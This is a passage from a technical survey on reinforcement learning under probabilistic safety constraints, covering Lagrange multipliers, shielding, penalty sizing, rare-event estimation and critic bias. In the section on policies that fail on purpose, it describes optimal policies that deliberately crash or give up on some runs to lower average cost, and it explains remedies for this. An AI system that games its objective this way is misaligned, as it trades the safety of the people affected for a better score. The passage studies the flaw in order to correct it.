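The multiplier λ converges to 2, as the theory predicts, but the policy never stops switching between giving up and trying. If the courier always gave up from some point on, λ would grow without limit. If it always tried, λ would drop below 2 and the best policy would change. The failure probability therefore keeps jumping between 1 and 0.5.

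The proof first shows that the failure probability, averaged over the iterations with the step sizes as weights, ends up at or below ε. This step is correct, and in the example the average tends to 0.75. The proof then uses the Stolz–Cesàro theorem to pass from the average to the final policy. But this theorem applies only if the individual failure probabilities converge, and the proof never shows that they do. An average of 0.75 can come from a policy that fails with probability 0.75 or, as in the example, from two policies that alternate.

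A version of the example satisfies the paper's assumptions, which include continuous dynamics and a safe set whose boundary the system hits with probability zero. The state is a number that starts at 0, and the safe set consists of the intervals from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5. Giving up moves the state to 1, which is unsafe. Trying has a cost of 1 and moves the state to a random point between 1 and 2, so half of the attempts end in the safe set. After that the state stays where it is. To make the dynamics continuous, a state x between 0 and 1 moves to x + (1 − x)(1 + ud), where u is 0 for giving up and 1 for trying, and d is uniform between 0 and 1. The costs are bounded and the sets are compact. Trying satisfies the required limit strictly, so strong duality holds as well.

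The claim also fails when the actions are continuous. Suppose u can be any number from 0 to 1 and carries a penalty of u. The smallest deterministic u within the limit is then 2/3, while tossing a coin between 0 and 1 still gives an expected penalty of only 0.5.

The claim holds when the failure probabilities converge to that of the final policy, for example when only one policy is optimal at the final λ and the policies approach it. Otherwise the remedy, as in 2023, is to keep a policy from each side of the final λ and mix them. The gap may also help explain why the vehicle exceeded its limit from 17 starting points. Cordiano and colleagues suggest approximation errors or too little training data. But where driving round the obstacle and driving through it are almost equally good, a small change in λ could switch the whole policy from one to the other. The published results aren't enough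 to distinguish these explanations.

### Policies that fail on purpose

The courier's coin toss is optimal, but half of the time the courier doesn't try to stay safe. The 2023 paper had already warned that optimal policies may deliberately break the safety constraint. Three years later, Schmid and colleagues studied this behaviour.

The problem is that the objective averages cost over all runs, including unsafe ones, so a failed run with a low cost lowers the average. If the rules allow 40% of runs to fail, the policy with the lowest average cost may give up immediately in 40% of runs. This can be reasonable when a violation does little harm, as when an office reaches 26 °C on a summer day. It makes no sense for an airline that wants to save fuel, because fuel saved on a flight that crashes has no value.

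The new objective counts only the cost of safe runs. The obvious way to do that, giving safe runs a weight of 1 and unsafe runs a weight of 0, has a flaw. A policy could then get rid of an expensive run by crashing it. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the optimisation choose a weight a between 0 and 1 for each trajectory, and use it in both the cost and the constraint:

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[a\cdot\text{cost}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[a\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{safe}]\right]\ge\alpha.$$

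For a given λ, a run contributes a · (cost − λ) if it is safe and a · cost if it is not. The best weight is therefore 1 for safe runs whose cost is below λ and 0 for all others. A run whose cost is λ or more gets a weight of 0 whether it is safe or not, so crashing it has no benefit.

For the courier, always trying is now an optimal policy. It succeeds half the time, and counting half of these successes is enough to meet the required 0.25. Tossing the coin and counting every success gives the same objective value. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a second optimisation that picks the safest of the tied policies, in this case always trying.

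The weight depends on the total cost of the run, so the state must include the cost so far as well as the safety flag. The cost adds a continuous dimension to the state. The paper proves that the enlarged problem is still a constrained Markov decision process with strong duality. It also bounds the safety lost by solving the problem on a grid, and this bound is proportional to the cell width.

In the experiments, a simulated robot has 15 steps to reach a target in a 10 × 10 area without entering forbidden zones, using as little drive as possible. A run that doesn't reach the target in time counts as unsafe, and the required safety probability is 0.6. The table gives the average cost of unsafe runs, then of safe runs.

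| Environment | Standard objective, dynamic programming | New objective, dynamic programming | New objective, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96; 16.38 | 6.85; 16.23 | 7.77; 15.30 |
| Simple-Slit | 0.68; 16.23 | 6.75; 14.31 | 11.67; 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 0.72; 13.30 | 6.83; 12.63 | 8.26; 14.45 |
| Balls | 0.73; 9.21 | 4.10; 7.04 | 5.28; 9.31 |

In Simple-Slit, the robot can reach the target by a short route through a narrow gap in the forbidden zone or a long route around it. Under the standard objective, unsafe runs have an average cost of 0.68 because the robot mostly stays near its starting point. When it does set off, it takes the long route, at a cost of 16.23. Under the new objective, it tries to reach the target every time and risks the gap. Its failures are real accidents, with an average cost of 6.75, and its successes have a cost of 14.31.

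Over all runs, the standard policy still has the lower cost, 9.46 against 11.39, as its objective requires. But the permitted risk does not lead it to a better route to the target. When Schmid and colleagues varied the required safety probability under the standard objective, the cost of the safe runs stayed the same, and only the share of runs that stayed at the start changed.

Under the new objective, the behaviour changes sharply with the multiplier λ. In the slit environment, the safety probability was 0.46 at λ = 14, 0.47 at λ = 16, 0.64 at λ = 18 and 0.96 at λ = 20. The average cost of safe runs rose from 12.41 to 16.99 over the same range. An engineer who set λ by hand could easily miss the target safety probability of 0.6.

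Schmid and colleagues also solved the new problem with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent receives λ only at the end, and only if it has reached the target, so an untrained agent almost never receives a reward. They therefore trained it in three stages. The first used a large λ and random starting positions, so that some runs began close to the target. The second kept λ large and used the true starting position. In the third, they lowered λ while the policy was safer than required and raised it while the policy was less safe, estimating the safety probability from 1,000 simulated runs per update.

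Training took between 91 minutes (Zigzag) and 132 minutes (Simple-Slit). Dynamic programming took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of λ. In Simple, the learned policy's safe runs had a lower cost than those from dynamic programming, which was limited to 50 sampled actions and a grid. Their cost was 14% higher in Simple-Slit and Zigzag, and 32% higher in Balls. The learned policy never used the slit, perhaps because training started from a very safe policy and got stuck near it.

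The comparison is slightly unfair to the learner. The averages the paper reports for each policy over all runs, safe runs and unsafe runs imply safety probabilities of about 0.63 to 0.66 for the learned policies and 0.57 to 0.62 for dynamic programming, and extra safety reduces drive. Learning also doesn't need a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The grid already required 562,500 cells for two position coordinates and the cost so far.

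### How large a fixed penalty must be

Many engineers skip the search for λ and pick a penalty by hand. A small penalty can be completely ineffective when task rewards are negative and a violation ends the episode, because failing lets the agent avoid all the remaining negative rewards. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of four states. Each move gives a reward of −1. The unsafe state is one move from the start, the goal is two moves away, and both end the episode. Failing immediately therefore gives a total reward of −1, while reaching the goal gives −2. The best policy is to fail as quickly as possible unless the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

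Longer tasks need larger penalties for failure. If each of 1,000 steps gives a reward of −0.1, ending the episode by failing at the first step avoids almost 100 in negative reward, so a penalty of 10 does not remove the incentive to fail early. Letting the episode continue after a violation, with the flag set to 0 and the negative rewards still applied, removes this particular incentive.

How large a penalty makes the safest policy optimal? Compare the safest policy A with another policy B, which fails more often. Let $G_A$ and $G_B$ be their expected task returns and $F_A$ and $F_B$ their failure probabilities. A is better if

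$$\lambda > \frac{G_B - G_A}{F_B - F_A}.$$

The penalty must exceed B's extra reward divided by its extra failure probability. For the courier, giving up increases the reward by 1 and the failure probability by 0.5, so the threshold is again 2.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues turn this into a general formula for tasks that end in a goal or an unsafe state. If D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy needs to end the episode, and C here stands for the smallest difference in safety between two policies, they replace the reward at an unsafe state with

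$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ bound the rewards per step. They call C the controllability of the environment. In the chain, D = 2 and C = 1, so the formula gives −2. If the moves often go wrong, C is small and the penalty has to be large. (Read literally, C is 0 as soon as two different policies are equally safe, so the comparison should cover only policies that differ in safety.)

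According to their theorem, any reward below this value makes the optimal policy as safe as possible, and any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe. The second half is too strong, because the formula covers the worst case and many tasks need a smaller penalty. For the courier, D = 1 and C = 0.5, so the formula gives −2. With a reward of −1.5 for failing, giving up is worth −1.5 and trying is worth 0.5 · (−1.5) + 0.5 · (−1) = −1.25, so trying, the safest policy, is still optimal.

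Estimating D and C from experience is difficult, so the practical algorithm uses the difference between the lowest and highest values the agent's value function has taken so far. This amounts to assuming C = 1. If the environment is random, accidents lower the value estimates, which increases the penalty.

A very large penalty is not a safe default either. On a small grid with a lava cell, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones slowed learning. If a policy can become safer in ever smaller steps, such as by driving slightly slower, the extra risk in the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, and there may be no finite penalty that makes the safest policy optimal. A limit δ avoids this because the multiplier only has to bring the failure probability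 down to δ.

### A risk allowance instead of a penalty

Probabilistic shielding uses a shield instead of a penalty. The shield is a filter that blocks some of the agent's actions before they reach the system. This shield uses an allowance b, the failure probability that the agent may still incur. The allowance starts at δ and becomes part of the state.

At each step, the agent chooses an action and divides its allowance among the possible next states x′. The shield permits the choice only if

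$$\sum_{x'} P(x'\mid x,a)\, b(x') \le b \qquad\text{and}\qquad b(x') \ge f(x') \text{ for every } x',$$

where f(x′) is the lowest failure probability achievable from x′ in the remaining steps. The backward recursion for the safety probability supplies f, which is 1 at unsafe states.

These two rules guarantee that the agent fails with probability at most b. This is true at the horizon, where a safe state has no risk left and an unsafe one has an allowance of at least 1. At any earlier step, the failure probability is the average of the failure probabilities at the next states. If the guarantee holds at those states, this average is at most the average of their allowances, which is at most b.

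On the icy roads with δ = 0.35, the shield blocks Steady, whose failure probability is 0.36, and permits Gamble, whose failure probability can be as low as 0.32. After choosing Gamble, the agent can give the gritted road an allowance of 0 and the forgotten road one of 0.70. The forgotten road's failure probability is at least 0.64, which leaves up to 0.06 for riskier driving there. The allowance is a probability that can rise or fall depending on where the agent ends up, whereas the safety budget of Sootla and colleagues records the harm done so far.

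The agent can pursue the task reward with any standard algorithm, because every policy the shield allows keeps the failure probability within δ. This guarantee also holds during training, including the first random attempts. Dual ascent gives no such guarantee, because it starts at λ = 0 with a policy that ignores safety.

With an allowance of 0.75, a shield that checks each action separately stops the courier from giving up, which needs an allowance of 1. The courier can then only try, at a cost of 1. To reach the optimal cost of 0.5, the courier must be able to toss the coin first and split the allowance between the outcomes, with 1 for giving up and 0.5 for trying. A shield that permits this also permits failing on purpose, so it doesn't fix a badly chosen objective.

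The shield's main drawback is that it needs the transition probabilities, at least for the part of the system that affects safety. Small errors in these transition probabilities add up over a long horizon, as they do with estimated survival probabilities.

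## Sampling noise when failures are rare

Searching for a multiplier requires the failure probability of every policy tried, which a learner has to estimate from sampled episodes. Schmid and colleagues used 1,000 simulated runs per estimate, which is plenty when the required safety probability is 0.6. But if a policy has a safety probability of 0.999, 1,000 runs contain one failure on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. An exact conversion doesn't change this, because the first-violation cost is 1 only when a trajectory fails, so the learner almost always sees a total cost of 0 when failures are rare.

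### How many episodes an estimate takes

Write p for the failure probability and suppose we run n independent episodes. Each has a total cost of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of p(1 − p). The average over n episodes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}.$$

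For an error of 10% at p = 0.001, n must be 0.999/(0.001 · 0.01), or about 100,000. When p is small, the formula is close to $1/\sqrt{pn}$, where pn is the expected number of failures. So an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are.

Comparing policies takes even more data. If one policy fails with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.0012, we need about 220,000 episodes from each before the difference is twice its standard error.

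In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 fails with probability 0.00036, so observing 100 failures takes about 280,000 episodes. At that rate, 50 episodes on a real robot would have a 98% chance of including no failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study outputs that a language model produces with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion runs.

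A conversion does reduce the noise if the risk of each step is known. The learner can then score trajectories from these risks instead of waiting for failures, as in the conversion that treats survival as a discount. On the icy roads, every trajectory under Steady scores 0.64, so there is no noise. Under Gamble, a trajectory scores 1 or 0.36, which lowers the variance from 0.22 to 0.10.

Yang and colleagues use this idea to check their estimates. Their main test event is that a chosen token appears somewhere in the output. At every position, the model computes the exact probability that this token comes next, so they add up these probabilities until the token appears or the output ends. Every run contributes to the total, and for the rarest events the relative standard error was about 1%. In physical systems, the risk per step is rarely known so precisely.

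### The gradient of the safety probability

To improve a policy, a learner also needs to know in which direction to change its parameters θ. The basic policy-gradient update from earlier points in the right direction on average. To see why, write the safety probability as the sum of $P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over all trajectories τ, where G is again 1 if the trajectory is safe and 0 if not. Only $P_\theta$ depends on θ, and $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \ln P_\theta$. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum of terms for the starting state, the actions and the transitions, and θ affects only the terms for the actions. Therefore

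$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe up to } T) = \mathbb{E}\left[G\,W\right], \qquad W = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t).$$

W is called the score of the trajectory. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived this formula by a recursion over steps and believe they were the first to give an explicit gradient for this constraint. The formula weights each action by the product of the indicators for the whole trajectory, whereas the ordinary policy gradient uses the rewards that follow the action.

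On an unsafe trajectory, G is 0, so the policy does not change. Chen and colleagues call this the main weakness of their method. In their test, an agent had 20 steps to cross a map with five round obstacles. A policy for one starting point worked after 40,000 training episodes, but the slowest case took 2,000,000.

Their 2023 paper replaces the unknown future by its expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe up to } T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \xi_t\, Q(S_t,A_t)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\right],$$

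where $\xi_t$ is the safety flag and Q is the probability of staying safe from the next step to the end. A trajectory that fails at step 15 now still contributes through its earlier actions. The price is that a critic has to learn Q, and an inaccurate critic biases the gradient.

Chen and colleagues prove that this change lowers the variance of the sum of the weights, but their theorem leaves out the score terms, so they call the lower variance of the gradient "merely an intuition". For any single step, the change can only reduce the gradient's variance, because the score term is fixed given the past, the state and the action, and the outcome is replaced by its expectation. The variance of the full gradient also includes covariances between steps, which neither argument bounds.

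### The exact constraint against the violation count

Using the exact gradient instead of a limit on the violation count adds noise. It can also improve the best possible task reward, but by at most $\hat\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$, according to the theorem of Chen and colleagues described earlier. They prove that the same quantity bounds the duality gap, the error from solving the exact problem through its multiplier.

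In a navigation task with fixed penalties, the exact version had a higher return at the same level of safety. The theorem's upper bound held but was sometimes far above the measured returns. The bound tightened as the required safety rose with a flexible policy, but not with a stiffer, 16-parameter policy tested on a map with one obstacle.

They then compared trained policies on three other tasks. In the lunar lander task, a spacecraft must land without exceeding a speed limit at any step, and the required safety probability was 0.95. The other two, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, are navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard benchmark.

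| Constraint | Lunar lander, safety | PointGoal1, return; safety | CarGoal1, return; safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 14.79; 80.6% | 17.65; 79.9% |
| Violation count | 89.0% | 5.63; 89.4% | 7.85; 89.4% |
| Exact, without critic | 93.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Exact, with critic | 95.3% | 6.76; 94.3% | 14.62; 99.1% |

On the lander, the critic version also had a return close to that of the unconstrained policy.

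A single failed training run may account for the safety gap in CarGoal1. Each figure comes from ten runs, and the count's mean of 89.38% has a standard deviation of 29.81 points. Nine runs at 99.3% and one at 0% would give almost exactly these numbers.

The theorem compares the best policies, which a noisy algorithm may not find. In Chen and Paternain's tests, described earlier, rewarding only whole safe trajectories gave low returns, and six-step windows did better because they reduced variance, though they added some bias. Most of the failure rates in the table are 5% or more, and at 0.1% the samples would contain far fewer failures.

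### Moving the weight onto the failures

Neither of the two gradient estimators subtracts a baseline, a constant b that replaces the weight G by G − b. In a given state, the average of $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta$ over actions is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The expected score is therefore zero, and

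$$\mathbb{E}[(G-b)\,W] = \mathbb{E}[G\,W] - b\,\mathbb{E}[W] = \mathbb{E}[G\,W].$$

With b = 1, this is the update for the first-violation cost. Successes contribute nothing to the update, and each failure makes the actions that preceded it less likely.

The average update is the same, but the noise is very different. Suppose a trajectory has 1,000 steps and each step adds an independent score with mean 0 and variance 1 to W, so that W has variance 1,000. If the scores are nearly unrelated to whether the trajectory fails, the variance of the estimate is about 1,000 times the average of (G − b)².

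| Failure probability | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 990 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1 | 0.999 |

At p = 0.001, subtracting a baseline of b = 1 reduces the variance from about 999 to about 1. Almost every trajectory is safe, and without a baseline each safe trajectory adds a large random score that the others have to cancel. Early in training, when nearly every trajectory fails, b = 1 increases the variance. The current estimate of the safety probability is a good baseline throughout training. Using the critic's value in each state as the baseline instead gives the actor-critic update described earlier.

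A variance of 1 is still large relative to the gradient, which equals −p times the average score of a failing trajectory. If that average is 1, the gradient is −0.001, while the estimate from one trajectory has a standard deviation of about 1. The relative error is then 1,000, and reducing it to 10% takes 100 million trajectories. Without the baseline, it would take about 100 billion.

No relation between scores and failures can remove this problem completely. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a bound for rewards that are zero outside an event of probability ε. In any direction, the mean of the gradient estimate divided by the square root of its mean square is at most √ε. To see this, write Z for one estimate and take expectations inside and outside the event:

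$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}} = \frac{\varepsilon\,|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{event}]|}{\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2 \mid \text{event}]}} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

With b = 1, the event is failure and ε = p. Rearranging the bound shows that the relative error of the gradient from n trajectories is at least $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pn)}$, the same formula as for estimating p. At p = 0.001, 100,000 episodes therefore give a relative error of at least about 10%, and the error is that low only if every failing trajectory has the same score.

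### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference estimates

A critic can learn the probability of failure from a given state using Monte Carlo or temporal-difference estimates. A Monte Carlo estimate is the share of sampled trajectories from that state that failed. It is unbiased, but it uses only the final outcome of each trajectory. A temporal-difference estimate uses the estimated values at the next states, so it is biased until those values are right. Its variance can be much lower, because it combines information from all trajectories that pass through the same state.

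Suppose a delivery drone loses its satellite signal with probability 0.1. If it does, it drifts towards a building with probability 0.1, and if it drifts, it hits the building with probability 0.1. The drone finishes safely unless all three happen, so its failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Suppose the drone can now choose between ten routes that differ slightly in how often the signal fails, and each route has data from 10,000 flights. Monte Carlo estimates each route's crash probability from about 10 crashes, with a relative error of 32%. A temporal-difference method that solves the Bellman equation on all the data combines two estimates. It estimates each route's chance of losing the signal from about 1,000 losses, with an error of 3%, and the chance of crashing after a loss from all ten routes together, with an error of 10%. The second error is the same for every route, so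 it does not affect their ranking.

The sharing is only valid if the state contains everything that affects the chance of failure. Suppose a lost signal were twice as dangerous on one route, but the state did not show which route the drone was on. The temporal-difference estimate would not reflect the difference, whereas a Monte Carlo estimate would with enough episodes.

Temporal difference learning can have a much smaller error than Monte Carlo. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, study a version that estimates all transition probabilities from data and solves the resulting linear equations. Their test system moves between neighbouring states on a line and rarely leaves the regions where it spends most of its time. The squared relative error of Monte Carlo can grow exponentially with the number of states m. They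 prove that for systems with mostly local transitions, the squared error of their version grows no faster than m³.

This result requires enough data from every state. With starting points spread evenly over the states, the method worked with up to 80 states. When starting points were drawn from the system's long-run distribution, which rarely visits the states between the regions where the system spends most of its time, errors grew exponentially again, and at 80 states the equations usually could not be solved.

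The drone example shows why. If all flights on one route begin normally, the estimate multiplies the share of flights that lost the signal, the share of those that drifted, and the share of drifting flights that crashed. The middle counts cancel, leaving crashes divided by flights, which is the Monte Carlo estimate. Cheng and Weare's analysis also covers only tables of values, and they warn that standard step-by-step temporal-difference learning is still slow when the event takes a long time to happen.

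Neural safety critics often learn from random samples of stored transitions, which contain few violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) therefore stores safe and unsafe transitions separately and draws a fixed share of every training batch from each store. This ensures that every batch includes failures, but it also changes the probabilities the critic learns. If 0.1% of transitions are unsafe and half of every batch comes from the unsafe store, a standard classifier without a correction would estimate an average state's risk at 0.5 instead of 0.001. That overestimate may suit a deliberately cautious filter, but it would be unsuitable as an estimate of the failure probability.

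### Splitting

Two families of methods from the 1950s make failures more frequent and correct for it. Multilevel splitting copies the runs that come closest to failing. In the drone example, it works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 flights until they lose the signal or finish safely. About 100 lose the signal.
2. Restart the simulator 1,000 times from the states of those 100, with fresh random disturbances. About 100 of these runs drift towards the building.
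3. Restart another 1,000 times from the drifting states. About 100 runs crash.

The estimate is the product of the three shares, 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.001. Splitting produces about 100 crashes, whereas 3,000 ordinary flights would produce about three, and multiplying the shares corrects for the copies. Each share has a relative error of $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1 \cdot 1000)}$, or 9.5%, so the product has an error of about 16%, compared with 58% for ordinary sampling with 3,000 flights. Splitting needs about 8,100 partial flights to reduce the error to 10%.

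*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes the algorithm as replacing one rare event with a chain of conditional events that are much easier to observe, and gives an unbiased estimator. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that a continuous system needs a function that measures how close each state is to failure. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) relates good choices of this function to the value function of a control problem. A rough critic can therefore be useful as this function even if it is too inaccurate to report as a failure probability.

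Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from any saved state, and it works poorly if the levels miss a route to failure. A motor fire, for example, can bring down a drone that still has its signal, so splitting would produce such crashes no more often than ordinary sampling does. If only two flights lose the signal in the first stage, every later run descends from one of those two, so the later runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs would.

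### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the probabilities instead. Suppose the simulator raises the chance of each of the drone's three mishaps from 0.1 to 0.5. Flights now crash with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. To correct for this, each crash counts with a weight equal to its true probability divided by its probability in the changed simulator:

$$w = \left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^3 = 0.008.$$

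The average weighted result is 0.125 · 0.008 = 0.001, as it should be. About 700 of these flights are enough for an error of 10%, which would take 100,000 ordinary flights.

Yang and colleagues split the relative variance into two parts. If a share r of the sampled runs fail, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right],$$

where D is the χ² divergence between the true distribution of failing trajectories and their distribution in the changed process. In the example, there is one way to crash, so D = 0 and the bracket is 0.875/0.125 = 7.

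Both parts are zero under the original process conditioned on failure. Every run then fails and has weight p, so a single run gives the exact answer. This process is the counterpart of the one conditioned on survival, which appeared in the exponential form of the safety probability. Simulating it requires multiplying each transition probability by f(x′)/f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure from state x. The drone's first mishap then has probability 0.1 · 0.01/0.001 = 1, so the signal always fails.

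The ideal cannot be used directly because f at the starting state is the unknown p. An approximate f is still useful for changing the simulator, although its errors affect the weights.

### When the weights degenerate

Adding the motor fire, which destroys the drone with probability 0.0005, raises the total failure probability in the example to about 0.0015. If the changed simulator was tuned to lose the signal, and a fire happens in it with a probability of only one in a million, each fire has a weight of 500. Estimating the total failure probability with an error of 10% then takes about 11 million flights, while ordinary sampling would need only 67,000.

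In 700 flights, there is a 99.93% chance that no fire occurs. All crashes then have the same weight of 0.008, and the apparent error is small even though the estimate, about 0.001, is a third too low. Yang and colleagues make the general point that the weights a sampler has observed cannot show that it covers all the ways to fail.

Long episodes also make the weights degenerate. A trajectory's weight is a product of one ratio per step, just as the safety probability is a product over steps. If the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the sampler uses 55% and 45%, each step increases the average squared weight by only 1%, but over 1,000 steps it grows by a factor of about 23,000. At that point, 100,000 such episodes give roughly as much information as four episodes sampled from the policy itself.

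A common protection is a defensive mixture, which draws a share α of the runs from the original process so that no weight can exceed 1/α. If 10% of the drone's flights use the unchanged simulator, the number of flights needed falls from 11 million to about 220,000. This is still more than ordinary sampling needs, but a mixture never needs more than roughly 1/α times as many. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to certify an upper limit on a failure probability.

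*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the sampling distribution so that its variance is finite, but notes that this alone does not make estimates stable for a fixed number of samples. For example, the motor fire's weight of 500 gives a finite variance but a misleading estimate.

Splitting has no probability ratios that can blow up in this way. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) notes that theory also requires a smoother guiding function for importance sampling than for splitting, and concludes that importance sampling is probably less robust.

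### Recent work on learned samplers and rare losses

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the language model to use as the sampler. Training raises the log-probability of the target token and penalises divergence from the original model, so that the copy doesn't settle on a few unnatural ways to produce the token. The penalty rises when the observed sample weights become too uneven. The researchers then compute the estimate from new samples drawn from the trained copy, using exact weights.

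Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For single-token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were accurate to within about a factor of 16. That is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to compare two similar policies. The tests also used events with a convenient training signal, which may be harder to find for a complicated failure.

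Policy gradients use the same weights when they reuse episodes from an earlier version of the policy. The variance of these weights can be infinite, but earlier analyses assumed it was finite. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) removes this assumption by using defensive sampling. The number of episodes needed to bring the gradient's size below ε then grows like ε⁻³, compared with ε⁻⁴ for the basic method. This improvement does not by itself make failures more frequent.

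*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extrapolates from large losses to larger ones. It fits a distribution from extreme value theory to the losses above a threshold and trains the policy on the average loss in the fitted tail. In a financial hedging task, its policies behaved much like conventionally trained ones in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios. The same method could be applied to a safety problem by using the distance to an obstacle in place of the financial loss, but it would miss a failure that ordinary near misses give no warning of, such as the motor fire.

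## Training neural networks on a single late reward

Even with plenty of failures in the data, a neural network can learn the wrong safety probability. If the agent receives its reward only at the horizon, an episode of 1,000 steps contains at most one reward. The learner has to infer from this single number which earlier actions mattered.

### How slowly the reward spreads

Q-learning corrects the estimate for a state using the estimate for the next state. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the algorithm updates states in the order it visits them. The first safe episode then changes only the estimate for the last step, the second can change the estimate for the step before, and so on. If each episode has 1,000 steps, the estimate for the starting state stays at 0 until the thousandth safe episode.

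Deep Q-networks (DQNs) train repeatedly on stored transitions, which spreads the effect of a late reward back to earlier steps faster. But they usually compute their targets from a slowly changing copy of the network. If each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current network, the reward's effect takes about 200 updates to travel back one step, or 200,000 updates to travel back 1,000 steps.

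None of this can happen until the agent completes a safe episode. If an untrained policy stays safe at each step with probability 0.95, it stays safe for 200 steps in about one of every 28,500 episodes. Until then, every training target is 0, so the estimates stay at 0 and don't distinguish one action from another. Schmid and colleagues started some training runs close to the target for this reason.

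Starting the estimates at 1 instead of 0 helps, because every failure then lowers an estimate. The updates are the same as when learning the first-violation cost from estimates of 0, since the two sets of estimates always add up to 1. The effect of a failure still travels back step by step, so the estimates take a long time to reflect a mistake made 300 steps before a crash.

### Errors that add up

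Bootstrapping means computing the target for one state from the estimates for others, as Q-learning does. It also passes on their errors. Let ε be the largest error that the network makes in fitting its targets, and let $E_j$ be the largest error in its estimates with j steps left. Averages and maxima do not enlarge an error, so

$$E_j \le E_{j-1} + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E_T \le T\varepsilon.$$

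For ε = 0.0005 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.5, which is useless for a probability. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound would be ε/(1 − γ) = 0.05, but discounting would also make the late reward too small to distinguish from the error.

Independent errors with mean zero partly cancel, so their total grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, to about 0.016 in this example. Errors with the same sign add up in full, and choosing the best action produces errors of this kind.

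Suppose five actions all have a true safety probability of 0.9, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of the five estimates is 0.923 on average. If each of the next three updates back in time adds the same bias, the estimate reaches 0.993, and a policy that fails 10% of the time seems to fail less than 1% of the time.

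With a failure cost, the agent picks the action with the smallest estimate, so the bias is towards underestimation, which is just as dangerous. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in two standard methods for constrained problems, CPO and PID Lagrangian. It compared each critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics consistently underestimated the cost in several environments. An action that earns a high reward but breaks the constraint can then look safe, so the agent chooses it.

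TD3 reduces the bias by training two critics and using the smaller of their reward estimates. For a failure cost, the larger estimate would be the cautious choice. Gao and colleagues instead store recently visited unsafe states and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. A weight on this extra cost rises when the critic's estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. The weight also shrinks as training goes on, because otherwise the critic would not end up with the true cost. In their experiments, the method reduced violations during training while the task reward stayed comparable.

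None of these corrections guarantees that the final estimate is accurate. Running the finished policy in new simulated episodes gives an estimate without this bias, because it doesn't involve picking the best of several noisy estimates.

### Shaping without changing the best policy

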